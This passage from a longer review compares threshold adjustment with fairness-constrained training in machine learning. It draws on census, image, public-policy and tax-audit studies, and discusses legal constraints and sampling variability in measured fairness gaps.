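The unconstrained models tended to have high accuracy and large gaps between groups, while many of the models trained with fairness constraints had smaller gaps and somewhat lower accuracy. Among the fairness methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM had the best trade-offs between accuracy and gap size, and learned fair representations lost a lot of accuracy. On the income task with four racial groups, the most accurate model had a large gap, 38 points, after unprocessing.

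But in all eleven tests, the single most accurate model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. The design favoured the other methods, because each was tried 50 times and the comparison included whichever attempt did best on the test data. For threshold adjustment, the model and cut-offs were chosen beforehand on the validation data.

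Some of the eleven tests provide weaker evidence than others. When the data included only Black and white people, the most accurate model had a gap below 10 points on four of the five census tasks and below 1 point on two of them, so almost any method would have looked fair. On the medical survey, the confidence intervals were too wide to rule out a real difference. The strongest evidence comes from the census tasks with four groups, especially the income task.

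Threshold adjustment also took much less computing time. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to fit as the boosted trees it was built on, and on some datasets it and grid search took up to a hundred times as long. FairGBM added little time. With threshold adjustment, a bank can try several gap sizes on the same scores, whereas most of the other methods need a new training run for each one.

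On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. The model was boosted trees with the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and boosted trees with grid search for moving house. A bank following the advice to "take the best unconstrained model" should therefore include models trained with fairness methods when it looks for the most accurate scores, and then set the cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt suggest that fairness methods may sometimes help a model generalise, or may benefit from their extra computation.

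Chance could also explain why a model trained with a fairness method came first three times out of five. Five of the six kinds of boosted-tree model in the study used such a method, so if all six produced equally good scores, one of those five would come first about five times in six. The three wins are therefore no evidence that fairness training improves the scores, though they do suggest that it doesn't have to damage them.

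### Why accurate scores are usually enough

The theory behind this result comes from Hardt and colleagues' original paper. A score is ideal if it equals the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows about the applicant, including group membership. If two applicants in the same group have the same ideal score, approving one instead of the other changes neither expected accuracy nor the group's expected error rates. The most accurate fair rule therefore needs only the score and the group, not the applicant's other features.

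Alabdulmohsin (2020) proved in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* that, under a wide range of fairness constraints, this best rule is a cut-off for each group, sometimes with a lottery among people exactly at the cut-off.

Real scores are not ideal, so Hardt and colleagues also bounded the added error. Let d be the largest difference between the real and ideal scores in the share of people above any cut-off, measured separately for repayers and defaulters in each group. The error of the best threshold rule is then at most 2√2 × d above the lowest error that any rule with equalised odds could achieve. This bound is 2.8 percentage points if d is one point, but 14 points if d is 5, which is too loose to be of much use. Nobody can measure d on real data, because nobody knows the ideal scores. The theorem explains why threshold adjustment could do well, and the experiment showed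 that it does. Cruz and Hardt think boosted trees probably come close to the ideal on large tables of data.

### When training discards what the cut-offs need

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) presents constructed cases where threshold adjustment fails badly. In one, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people, and a single other feature matches it for 90%. A classifier that gives only yes-or-no answers and minimises its errors will rely on group alone. It will approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other, and be right 95% of the time. Its answers show only which group a person belongs to, so no later adjustment can find the good borrowers within a group. Adjustment can equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which is right half the time. Yet a rule based on the other feature satisfies equalised odds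 and is right 90% of the time.

The problem disappears if the model reports probabilities. In the favoured group, people with the feature have a 99% chance of repaying and people without it have a 68% chance. In the other group, the chances are 32% and 1%. Cut-offs of 80% in the first group and 20% in the second approve exactly the people with the feature, so threshold adjustment produces the 90% rule.

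Having the model output probabilities doesn't help in a second example, where it can use only one input. It picks group membership because that is the best single predictor, and the other feature never enters the score. This case seems more likely in practice, since some organisations use short scorecards that staff can work out by hand. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be part of training, followed by a correction on fresh data. That conclusion is right for very simple models and for models that output only decisions. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of the problem in their data, where the best models were flexible and produced scores.

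### Images, small groups and reused data

Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data and measured only gaps in error rates. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on images. They trained networks on the CelebA celebrity photographs, aiming for demographic parity, and required each method to cut the selection gap by 80% on eight tasks, such as predicting whether a person is smiling or wears glasses. Separate cut-offs for each group met this target on all eight tasks, relabelling the training data met it on four, and a penalty on the gap met it on one. Where several methods reached the target, their accuracy was similar.

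Threshold adjustment can widen a selection gap that was already small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) applied the Fairlearn library's version to eight evaluations from seven data sources, including COMPAS, folktables, loans and school grades. The adjustment narrowed the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points.

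Most of the failures with large gaps came from how the gap was measured. The gap was the difference between the most and least favoured groups, and the COMPAS test data contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people raised the number of successes to 13 out of 14.

The last failure was a random forest that predicted students' grades. It had fitted its training data perfectly, and the software chose the cut-offs on the same data. The gap on test data then grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cut-offs on held-out records instead, the gap fell to 0.7 points. With only 395 students, the exact figures are unreliable, but a random forest on the medical survey showed the same pattern. Cruz and Hardt avoided this problem by choosing their cut-offs on validation data.

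Narla also found that adjustment equalized default predictions across income groups in consumer loans by raising them for every group. Before adjustment, boosted trees predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and 2.8 times as often for low earners as for high earners. After adjustment the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, twice the true default rate. A lender using the adjusted model would refuse far more poor borrowers than before. Part of the change came from the software's objective, which weighted accuracy on defaulters and repayers equally. Narla did not separate this effect from that of the constraint.

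These tests did not include in-processing methods, so they are not evidence for or against Cruz and Hardt's ranking. The 2026 experiments on differentially private records, described in the section on the reductions method, compared in-processing with post-processing, and post-processing performed slightly better.

### If the decision-maker can't use group membership

The best reply from defenders of constraints is that threshold adjustment may not be an option. The law may forbid separate cut-offs for women and men, and a bank may not know an applicant's race. A constrained model can apply one formula to everyone.

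In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested the shared formula on data from an invented company that had hired purely on work experience, of which men had more. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to hiring but longer on average among women. They trained a classifier with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and without sex as an input. It hired men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. Some short-haired women with over 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience gained them.

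The same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Faculty had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections, then trained a model with the covariance constraint to correct it. The constraint turned 43 acceptances in the test data into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Separate cut-offs could have avoided this, because they keep the order of candidates within each group and can leave every woman's acceptance in place.

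Lipton and colleagues also proved that a rule without access to group membership is never more accurate than the best separate cut-offs, if both select the same share of each group. They compared the two approaches on public data. The selection ratio below is the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's, and the last column shows what separate cut-offs achieved at the constrained model's accuracy.

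| Task | Ratio and accuracy, unconstrained | Ratio and accuracy, constrained | Ratio with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31%, 85% | 29%, 85% | 53% |
| Credit card default | 88%, 82% | 85%, 74% | 100% |
| Employee departures | 65%, 87% | 69%, 86% | 100% |
| Customer departures | 49%, 80% | 84%, 79% | 100% |
| Marketing | 82%, 89% | 102%, 89% | 100% |

Separate cut-offs did better than the constraint on every task except marketing, where both came close to equality. On the first two tasks, the constraint moved the ratio further from 100%, although Zafar and colleagues had brought it close to 100% on similar income data, so the table may understate what a well-tuned constraint can do. The customer data give a fairer comparison, and there separate cut-offs had a smaller but still substantial advantage.

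Lohaus and colleagues looked for the same behaviour inside neural networks. They trained networks on the celebrity photographs with a penalty on the selection gap, without giving them the protected attribute as an input. They then predicted that attribute from each network's last internal layer. In 71 of 72 experiments, a stronger penalty made the attribute easier to predict, because the networks had learned to separate the groups and treat them differently. When the task was to predict whether a person counted as "attractive", the researchers could recover the person's sex with 98% accuracy.

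A second experiment tested whether the networks acted on this information. The researchers trained an ordinary network with two outputs, a score f for the task and a prediction g of the person's sex. They combined the two as

f + a₁ × g + a₂

and chose a₁ and a₂ to imitate a network trained for fairness. This amounts to a separate cut-off for each predicted sex. The imitation agreed with the fair network about as often as a second fair network did when trained from a different random start. Replacing each person's predicted sex with the opposite one changed up to 30% of the decisions, whereas retraining changed only about 7%.

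So the penalty had implicitly produced something very close to threshold adjustment. The effect was strong only where the original gap was large and the penalty closed most of it. When the networks predicted smiling, the gap shrank only from 15 points to 10, and few decisions depended on predicted sex. Photographs are also an extreme case, because a face usually reveals a person's sex. The data on master's applicants, by contrast, predicted sex only a little better than chance.

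### What the law allows

This similarity matters under US discrimination law. According to Lohaus and colleagues (2022), a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids "different cutoff scores" by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment-related tests, even for affirmative action. An employer who adjusts cut-offs by group would openly break this rule. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a constrained network can also amount to disparate treatment if it has the same systematic effect, because courts consider how a system treats similar people as well as what its designers declare. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a Supreme Court case in which the plaintiffs argued that officials had used location as a proxy for race.

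Legal scholars disagree about this. In Lohaus and colleagues' summary, Joshua Kroll and co-authors thought the safest course was to build fairness into the original design rather than change scores afterwards. Jason Bent argued that using race in training together with a fairness constraint already shows an intention to treat races differently. Deborah Hellman thought even using a protected attribute when making a decision could sometimes be lawful. Lohaus and colleagues take a middle position, in which the answer depends on how the particular system behaves. They think constraints on error rates are easier to defend than demographic parity, because these constraints aim to make a model work equally well for every group. An employer could also argue that the original scores came from biased records, so two people with the same score may not be in similar situations.

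Their analysis covers education, employment and housing. Lending falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. Narla points out that the act does not adopt the four-fifths rule, which is a guideline for employment. Training a lending model to a selection ratio of 0.8 therefore does not meet a legal standard for credit. Lohaus and colleagues read EU law as leaving more room than US law to correct indirect discrimination, the rough equivalent of disparate impact. These are computer scientists' readings of the law, mostly from 2022, so they can't settle whether a particular system is lawful today.

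The legal reply is therefore strong where a rule bans explicit group cut-offs, as with employment tests, but it is much weaker as a moral argument. A constraint can close a blind model's selection gap only by changing how the model uses features related to group membership. Some people will then get a different decision because they resemble the other group. Separate cut-offs at least make the different treatment visible, so a court or the public can argue about it.

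Some methods partly solve the practical problem of not knowing an applicant's group. The two-output network predicts group membership from the photograph and came very close to the accuracy of cut-offs based on the recorded attribute. *CAFP* (2026) describes another post-processing method, which averages two queries to the trained model for each person and needs no group labels at prediction time. Predicting group membership works less well when the features are only weakly related to it, and each wrong prediction applies the wrong group's cut-off to someone.

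## Four public policy problems

In the census comparison, there was no limit on how many people a model could select. Most public programmes have a fixed number of places, since a county, for example, can pay for only so many outreach workers. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani tested constrained training under this condition in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). The constraint slightly narrowed the gap between groups in three of the four problems and widened it in the fourth. Setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the gap in all four.

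### The decisions and the data

Three of the problems came from projects with public bodies. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people who were likely to return to jail. The city of San Jose had to choose which apartment buildings and other shared properties to inspect first. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to help students who were likely to drop out.

The fourth problem uses public data from DonorsChoose, a non-profit website where American teachers ask for money for their classrooms. Lamba and colleagues had no partnership with the organisation. They imagined a programme that would advise teachers whose projects might miss their funding goal.

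| Problem and outcome | Records | Places | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County: jailed within a year | 61,192 people | 500 | 12% | White and non-white people |
| San Jose: violation within a year | 4,593 properties | 500 | 43% | Areas with median income above and below $55,000 |
| El Salvador: not back at school next year | 801,242 students | 10,000 | 25% | Students too old for their grade, and others |
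| DonorsChoose: not funded within four months | 210,310 projects | 1,000 | 24% | High-poverty schools and others |

All four programmes offer help, so the most serious error is to miss someone who needs it. Lamba and colleagues therefore aimed for equal true positive rates and measured the gap by dividing one group's rate by the other's. They measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected people who actually have the outcome.

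Ordinary training produced large gaps in true positive rates in every problem. Lamba and colleagues put the gaps at 30% to 100%, so one group's rate was up to twice the other's. A companion paper by the same three researchers, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, gives a wider range for the same problems. In that paper, the rate was 50% higher for white people in Johnson County, and the gap reached 250% in El Salvador. Neither paper explains why the ranges differ, but the El Salvador figure is unstable because it averages only five school years, one of which had a small gap. In San Jose, the models favoured higher-income areas.

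### Training on the past and testing on later periods

A random split of the records would let a model learn from events that had not yet happened when officials had to decide. The researchers instead used three groups of records in order of time:

1. They trained many models on the earliest group.
2. They used the next group to choose a model and to work out how many places each protected group should get.
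3. They retrained the model with the second group's records included, made selections from the latest group and checked what had happened to those people.

They then moved all three groups forward in time and repeated the test. This gave ten test periods each for Johnson County and DonorsChoose, nine for San Jose and five for El Salvador. This test is harder than one using a random split because policies and populations change between periods, but an agency faces the same difficulty when it uses a model.

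When using separate cut-offs, the researchers kept each group's number of places, rather than its cut-off score, from one period to the next. If equalising true positive rates in one period meant giving 75 of 100 places to Black people and 25 to white people, they used the same numbers in the next period. Scores tend to drift over time, so fixed cut-offs could have selected more people than the programme could help.

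### How the constrained models fared

Lamba and colleagues used Zafar's constraint on false negative rates. Equalising these also equalises true positive rates, because the two add up to 100% in each group. The team set the tolerance at 0.0001 to remove the gap entirely, and gave the places to the people with the highest scores.

The tolerance is less strict than it looks because Zafar's method limits the covariance, which is only a proxy for the difference in error rates. The paper writes the constraint as a limit on the difference itself, which would allow a gap of only a hundredth of a percentage point.

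The researchers left out the Fairlearn toolkit because it returned only yes-or-no answers, and a programme with 500 places needs a ranking. If the toolkit selects 5,000 people, the agency has to pick 500 at random, which wastes most of what the model has learned. The researchers had tried this on the DonorsChoose data, with poor results.

The next table summarises how each method changed the gap. Lamba and colleagues show the sizes of these changes only in graphs.

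| Method | Johnson County | San Jose | El Salvador | DonorsChoose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint in training | Slightly narrower | Slightly narrower | Clearly wider | Slightly narrower |
| Removing the protected attribute | Somewhat wider | No change | Somewhat narrower | Somewhat narrower |
| Resampling the training data | Not closed | Not closed | Often narrower | Often narrower |
| Separate cut-offs | Closed or nearly closed | Closed or nearly closed | Closed or nearly closed | Closed or nearly closed |

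Removing the attribute moderately reduced precision in El Salvador. Six versions of resampling each changed the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data, and nothing indicated in advance which would help. One of them left high-poverty schools on DonorsChoose with no places.

The researchers also tried choosing a fairer model from the many they had trained. On DonorsChoose, this removed the gap but reduced precision by nearly half. In Johnson County, precision fell substantially, and one group's true positive rate was still 27% higher than the other's.

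Separate cut-offs barely affected precision. Applying them to the constrained models also closed the gap, but the combination was no more precise than cut-offs alone. An agency that can use separate cut-offs would therefore have gained nothing from the constraint.

The study tested only one method of constrained training, at one tolerance, and that method was designed for linear classifiers. The unconstrained model was the most precise of a large set that included random forests and boosted trees, so any difference in precision could come from the type of model. The researchers had also developed the version of separate cut-offs that performed best, which makes an independent replication more valuable.

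### Why the constraint missed the people selected

Zafar's constraint compares errors at the classifier's decision boundary. When there are only enough places for people who score well above that boundary, the people selected can be very different from the full group the model would accept.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 160 people who need help, and a model sorts everyone into three score bands. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that 80% of people in each of the high and middle bands need help.

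| Score band | A: people / in need | B: people / in need |
|---|---|---|
| High | 80 / 64 | 20 / 16 |
| Middle | 80 / 64 | 140 / 112 |
| Low | 500 / 32 | 500 / 32 |

The model's boundary lies between the middle and low bands. It correctly identifies 128 of the 160 people in need in each group, a true positive rate of 80% in both, so the constraint holds exactly. But if the programme has only 100 places, people in the high band fill them, and the true positive rate is then 40% in group A and 10% in group B.

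Tightening the tolerance wouldn't help, because in Zafar's formula a person in need who is on the correct side of the boundary contributes zero, however high their score. The constraint therefore doesn't control the order of people above the boundary, and that order decides who gets a place.

Separate cut-offs can give each group 50 places. In each group, 40 of those places go to people in need. In B, 16 of these people come from the high band and 24 from the middle band. The true positive rate is 25% in both groups, and 80 of the 100 places still go to people who need them.

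Lamba and colleagues give the same explanation and say their results are not a criticism of constrained training in general. Rodolfa and colleagues add a direct comparison from Johnson County, where the constrained model's top 500 people were chosen no more equally than an unconstrained model's top 500. But neither paper reports whether the constraint worked at the original boundary. If it failed there too, limited places would not be the whole explanation.

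### A second test, on tax audits

A different group, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), made that check in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using data from the US tax authority, the IRS, on about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random audits show how common misreporting is in the whole population, whereas ordinary audits mainly cover people the IRS already suspects.

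The task was to predict who had understated their tax by at least $200. The IRS had audited an average of 0.644% of taxpayers in those years, so the researchers selected the same share. They compared ten income groups of equal size. They trained random forests under three constraints, using Fairlearn's version of the reductions method, and ranked taxpayers by predicted probability, which got around the obstacle of Fairlearn's yes-or-no output.

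The constraints held across all predictions on the training data. Under the equal opportunity constraint, true positive rates ranged from 97.9% to 99.6% across the income groups. Under demographic parity, the model flagged between 34.8% and 36.8% of each group.

The parity model flagged all ten income groups at nearly the same rate in training, but the few people it selected for audit in the test data included essentially nobody from the four highest income groups. The example above showed the same pattern with a less flexible model and a different constrained method.

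The equal opportunity model did somewhat better. It caught between 0.9% and 3.4% of misreporters, depending on their income group, while the unconstrained model caught between 0% and 5.6%. The constraint seems to have narrowed the gap between income groups without eliminating it. These percentages are rough, because 0.644% of the test data is only about a hundred tax returns, spread over ten groups.

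The improvement was expensive. The table scales the results up to all US taxpayers for one year.

| Random forest | Revenue found | Audits that found no significant misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Demographic parity | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Equal opportunity | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Equalised odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
| Audit rate may not fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
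| Predicts the amount owed, no constraint | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

Enforcing equal opportunity cut revenue by more than three-quarters. Revenue is a harsh measure here, because the model was trained to find misreporters, not large sums. The share of wasted audits, which is closer to what the model was trained for, also rose by nearly 9 percentage points.

The fifth row shows a rule that Black and colleagues applied directly to the list of audits after training, which cost only $50 million. The rule enforces a different fairness goal from equal opportunity, so the two are only loosely comparable, but that goal was met among the people selected.

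Without any fairness constraint, a model that predicted the amount owed moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled revenue. However, audits of high earners take more staff time. When the researchers fixed the total cost of audits at $125 million, the audits chosen by this model found $2.2 billion, compared with $3.7 billion for those chosen by the model that predicted who had misreported.

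Threshold adjustment also failed in its standard Fairlearn form. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, it left audit rates by income unchanged because it moved the cut-offs for a yes-or-no prediction, which were far below the scores of the people selected. Lamba and colleagues succeeded with separate cut-offs because they chose them to fill the number of places available. An agency therefore has to impose equality on the list it will use, which neither constrained method did.

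The choice of selection rule also matters in employment services. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, predicted long-term unemployment from German administrative records and found that different rules for classifying job seekers affected fairness very differently. They did not test a training constraint.

### What equal rates cost

In the four policy problems, separate cut-offs changed precision by less than one percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of them, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. The small size of the measured changes is more convincing than the significance tests, which alone would be weak evidence because a real loss could easily go undetected with five to ten test periods per problem.

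In Johnson County, the true positive rate for white people had been 40% to 100% higher than for Black people, and separate cut-offs brought the two rates close together. The results for Hispanic people varied more, probably because they made up only about 11% of each test group. The loss of accuracy also stayed small when the researchers varied the number of places.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that equality reduced accuracy so little because places were scarce. When many more people need help than can get it, the next people on the list are almost as likely to need help as those just above them. That was true in the example above, so moving places from A to B did not reduce the number that went to people in need. But suppose only 40% of B's middle band needed help and the rest of its 160 people in need were in the low band. Equal true positive rates would then require 40 places for A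 and 60 for B, and only 64 of the 100 places would go to people in need, down from 80.

The researchers did not test this explanation, and later evidence only partly supports it. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) measured how much precision was lost at different selection rates on six public datasets. On four of them, including Adult and COMPAS, the loss was greatest when few people were selected. The loss was negligible at very low selection rates only if many more people had the outcome than there were places available and the model predicted well enough.

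El Salvador meets the first condition. The programme could help 10,000 of about 300,000 students a year in the state of San Salvador, or 3%, while about 25% dropped out. An agency that predicts a rarer outcome or has a weaker model may have to give up more accuracy to achieve equality.

True positive rates can also be equal across groups but low. About 75,000 of those students would drop out, and the model was right about twice as often as random selection, so the programme would reach roughly 5,000 of them. If the rates were equal, over-age students and their classmates who would drop out would each have about a 7% chance of getting help.

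When the number of places is fixed, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another. In the example, 24 people in need in group A lose their places to 24 people in need in group B. The same number of people in need get help, so this isn't levelling down, but the policy still needs a justification that the people in A could accept.

The tests also don't show whether the help worked. Lamba and colleagues point out that a student with an afternoon job may be unable to attend extra tutoring, and a caseworker may ignore the model's advice. Jail bookings in Johnson County depend partly on policing, as do re-arrests in the COMPAS data.

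### Newer tests on council and college records

Two 2026 studies tested other fairness methods on public records, but neither imposed a hard limit during training. The tax study is therefore still the closest independent check on the results from the four policy problems.

Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, predicted crime rates for local areas in Bristol, England, and tested four methods that resample, alter or reweight the training data. They compared prediction error between areas with high and low shares of various racial and religious groups, and counted a method as effective if it reduced the difference by more than 25%. Only three results met this threshold when the researchers trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on data from 2022, compared with six when they split the same data randomly.

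A neural network's results show how misleading a random split can be. The table gives the difference in average error, in crimes per 1,000 people, between areas with high and low shares of Chinese residents.

| Method | Random split | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Oversampling | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| Mixing existing records | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Adding noise | 10.9 | 24.4 |
| Reweighting | 10.8 | 14.6 |

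Every method narrowed the gap when tested on a random split of the data and widened it when tested on the later year. Some of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs, but the contrast supports testing policy models on later periods. Bo and colleagues suggest that policy changes and the pandemic made the later data different. Their models predict rates for areas, not decisions about individuals, so the study can't show how many people would have gained or lost.

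In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of correcting a model's outputs on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. The model predicted which students would succeed, so that advisers could contact those who might not. The researchers assumed the college had bought the model and could not retrain it, as is common with commercial systems.

The corrections moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the differences. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Correcting outputs is therefore not inherently reliable. Separate cut-offs worked in the four policy problems, but other ways of correcting outputs may not.

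## Whether gains hold on new samples, in later years and in live use

Chance probably explains part of why the results for Hispanic people in Johnson County varied so much between test periods. Chance can also produce an apparent gain from a fairness constraint.

### How much a gap moves by chance

Suppose a test sample contains 50 people from a small group who would repay, and the classifier approves 70% of such people in the long run. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

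√(r × (1 − r) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 13 points in each direction. A measured gap of 5 points is therefore compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of 15 points, even if the other group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly.

Measured gaps also tend to be too large when the true gap is small, because researchers usually report the absolute difference, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With samples of this size, two groups with identical true rates would show an average gap of about 5 points. Even a constraint that worked perfectly would therefore seem to leave a small gap.

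To distinguish a 5-point gap from zero at the 95% level, the test needs about 320 people in the small group who would repay. If only one in ten would repay, that means 3,200 people from the group. Even then, the test would detect a true 5-point gap only about half the time. With Narla's minimum group size of 30, the standard error is 9 points when the selection rate is 50%.

A change in the gap can be measured more precisely than the gap itself if both models classify the same people. Suppose a test sample includes 50 qualified people from one group. The constrained model approves 5 of them whom the original model refused, and refuses nobody whom the original approved. The group's true positive rate rises by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4 points. If the researchers had tested each model on a separate sample of 50 qualified people, the standard error would be about 9 points.

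### Nine datasets, a hundred splits each

A new random split changes which people are in the training data and which are in the test data. *Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2020) tested three corrections on 100 splits of each of nine datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and the Framingham Heart Study. All three corrections were pre- or post-processing methods applied to random forests, so the results are only indirect evidence about constrained training.

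One of the corrections was reweighting. It gives each person the weight

P(y) × P(a) / P(y, a)

where y is the outcome and a is the group. If two groups are equally large and 50% of A and 30% of B repay, people in B who repay get a weight of 1.33 and people in A who repay get 0.8. The other two corrections were the usual post-processing method for equalised odds and a more general post-processing method, NLinProg, which the researchers designed themselves.

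The same method on the same dataset improved fairness on some splits and worsened it on others. On four of the nine datasets, including Adult, no method reached full equality. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was usually about ten times that in accuracy.

The study's design explains some of this. Each test used a tenth of the data, which is only 100 people for German Credit, so sampling error alone would scatter the results widely. The choice of fairness measure also put equalised odds at a disadvantage, because on six datasets the measure was how often positive or negative predictions were correct in each group, which equalised odds doesn't control. In a follow-up on Adult with logistic regression, applying equalised odds more strongly made this measure steadily worse, as Agrawal and colleagues say is expected. NLinProg, which targeted this measure, improved it but lost accuracy.

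Agrawal and colleagues also tried applying each correction at partial strength. At half strength, for example, a weight of 1.33 becomes 1.17. Partial correction gave fairer results on new data than full correction in only 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method. Even some of those may be due to chance, because a method has many partial strengths but only one full strength, so a partial one will sometimes come out best by luck. Trying weaker settings on validation data makes sense, but these results don't show that weaker correction is generally better.

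### What the variance theorem covers

Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter with a theorem about an objective that includes a fairness penalty:

λ × average loss + (1 − λ) × φ(r_a, r_b)

Here φ penalises a difference between the two groups' rates, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. When researchers calculate this objective from a sample of m people, it varies around its true value with variance V/m. Part of V comes from the penalty:

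(1 − λ)² × (k_a² × s_a² / π_a + k_b² × s_b² / π_b)

For each group, π is its share of the population, s² is the variance of the individual decisions used to compute its rate, and k is how steeply the penalty changes with that rate. A rare group has a small π, which makes its term large.

If the penalty is the difference between the rates, k is 1 or −1 and s² is r × (1 − r). With 1,000 people, 5% of them in the small group, and a rate of 70%, the small group contributes 0.21 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.0042 to the variance, leaving out the factor (1 − λ)². The square root is 0.065, the same standard error as before, so this part of the theorem describes ordinary sampling error that enters through the penalty.

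Agrawal and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that imposing fairness makes it less certain where the best decision boundary lies. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it treats the classifier as fixed and describes only how noisily a sample measures the objective. It also requires a smooth penalty, but the absolute gap has a kink at zero, where a perfect correction would end up. They predict that the standard deviation grows in proportion to 1/π, but their formula implies 1/√π, so a group a quarter of the size would double the standard deviation. They are right that variation increases as a group gets smaller. In a simulation with 20,000 artificial records, the fairness measure varied more when one group was rare.

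Sampling error also affects constrained training, although the trade-off set by λ doesn't carry over directly because there is no fixed penalty weight. The algorithm uses a sample to decide whether a model meets the limit, so with 50 relevant people in the small group, a model that just meets a 5-point limit could have a true gap of 15 points. The theorem may even understate the problem, because training considers many models and keeps one whose measured gap is within the limit, which favours models whose gap happens to be small in the sample.

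### Constrained methods on repeated splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared three in-processing methods with a pre-processing method. The three were Zafar's covariance constraint, Prejudice Remover and a method that trains a separate simple model for each group. Only Zafar's method imposes a constraint. The study ran each method on ten random splits of each of five datasets, with two-thirds of the records for training.

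A single method's results varied greatly between train-test splits, and no method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every dataset. On Adult, the covariance constraint may have had the best balance of accuracy and equality between men and women, but its selection ratio varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a poor choice. The ratio varied even more when they combined race and sex into one attribute.

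Sampling error in the test set explains some of these results better than others. One dataset covers 118 firefighters, which leaves about 39 for testing, so a single extra promotion could change a group's rate by several points. The Adult tests had about 10,000 people. If a third were women, with selection rates of 10% for women and 20% for men, sampling error would typically move the ratio of the two rates by only about 0.03. Much larger swings would have to come from differences between the trained models.

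*Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. The study ran 18 versions of 13 fairness methods on ten random splits of the Adult dataset, and the results of most versions varied little between splits. Results on COMPAS and German Credit were similar. Most methods also gave stable results on Adult once they had at least 1,000 training records.

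Poor tuning may explain part of the disagreement. *FairPrep* (Schelter, He and colleagues, 2019) found that the variability in earlier studies often came from not tuning the models' settings. But Islam and colleagues used the suggested settings for several methods and still got stable results.

How they measured fairness may matter more. Islam and colleagues always divided the smaller selection rate by the larger, so ratios of 0.8 and 1.25 both count as 0.8. A method could look stable even if it favoured men on one split and women on the next. Friedler and colleagues kept the direction, so their measure would show the reversal. Because the reversal matters a great deal to applicants, researchers should report the direction of the gap on every split, which requires no extra model training.

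### How much unfairness comes from a single training run

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tested whether slightly different training records lead to different decisions about the same people in the test data. They drew 101 random samples from the training data, trained a model on each and compared the models' decisions. They repeated this for ten splits of the data.

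Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person:

1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

B is the number of models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes". If 80 of the 101 models predict "yes", self-consistency is 0.67. An even split gives about 0.5, so the decision depends almost entirely on which model the bank happened to train. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

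Cooper and colleagues then took a vote among the models and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. About 87 of the 101 models have to agree to reach that level. In a second version, each vote came from a group of models, which made disagreement less common. The table gives the gaps in error rates in percentage points.

| Data and error rate | Single models, on average | Vote | Vote among groups of models |
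|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, false negatives by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, false positives by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Voting clearly narrowed the gap on Adult. On the mortgage data, it reduced errors in both groups but helped non-Hispanic applicants more, so the gap widened slightly. The gap on COMPAS was small with or without voting.

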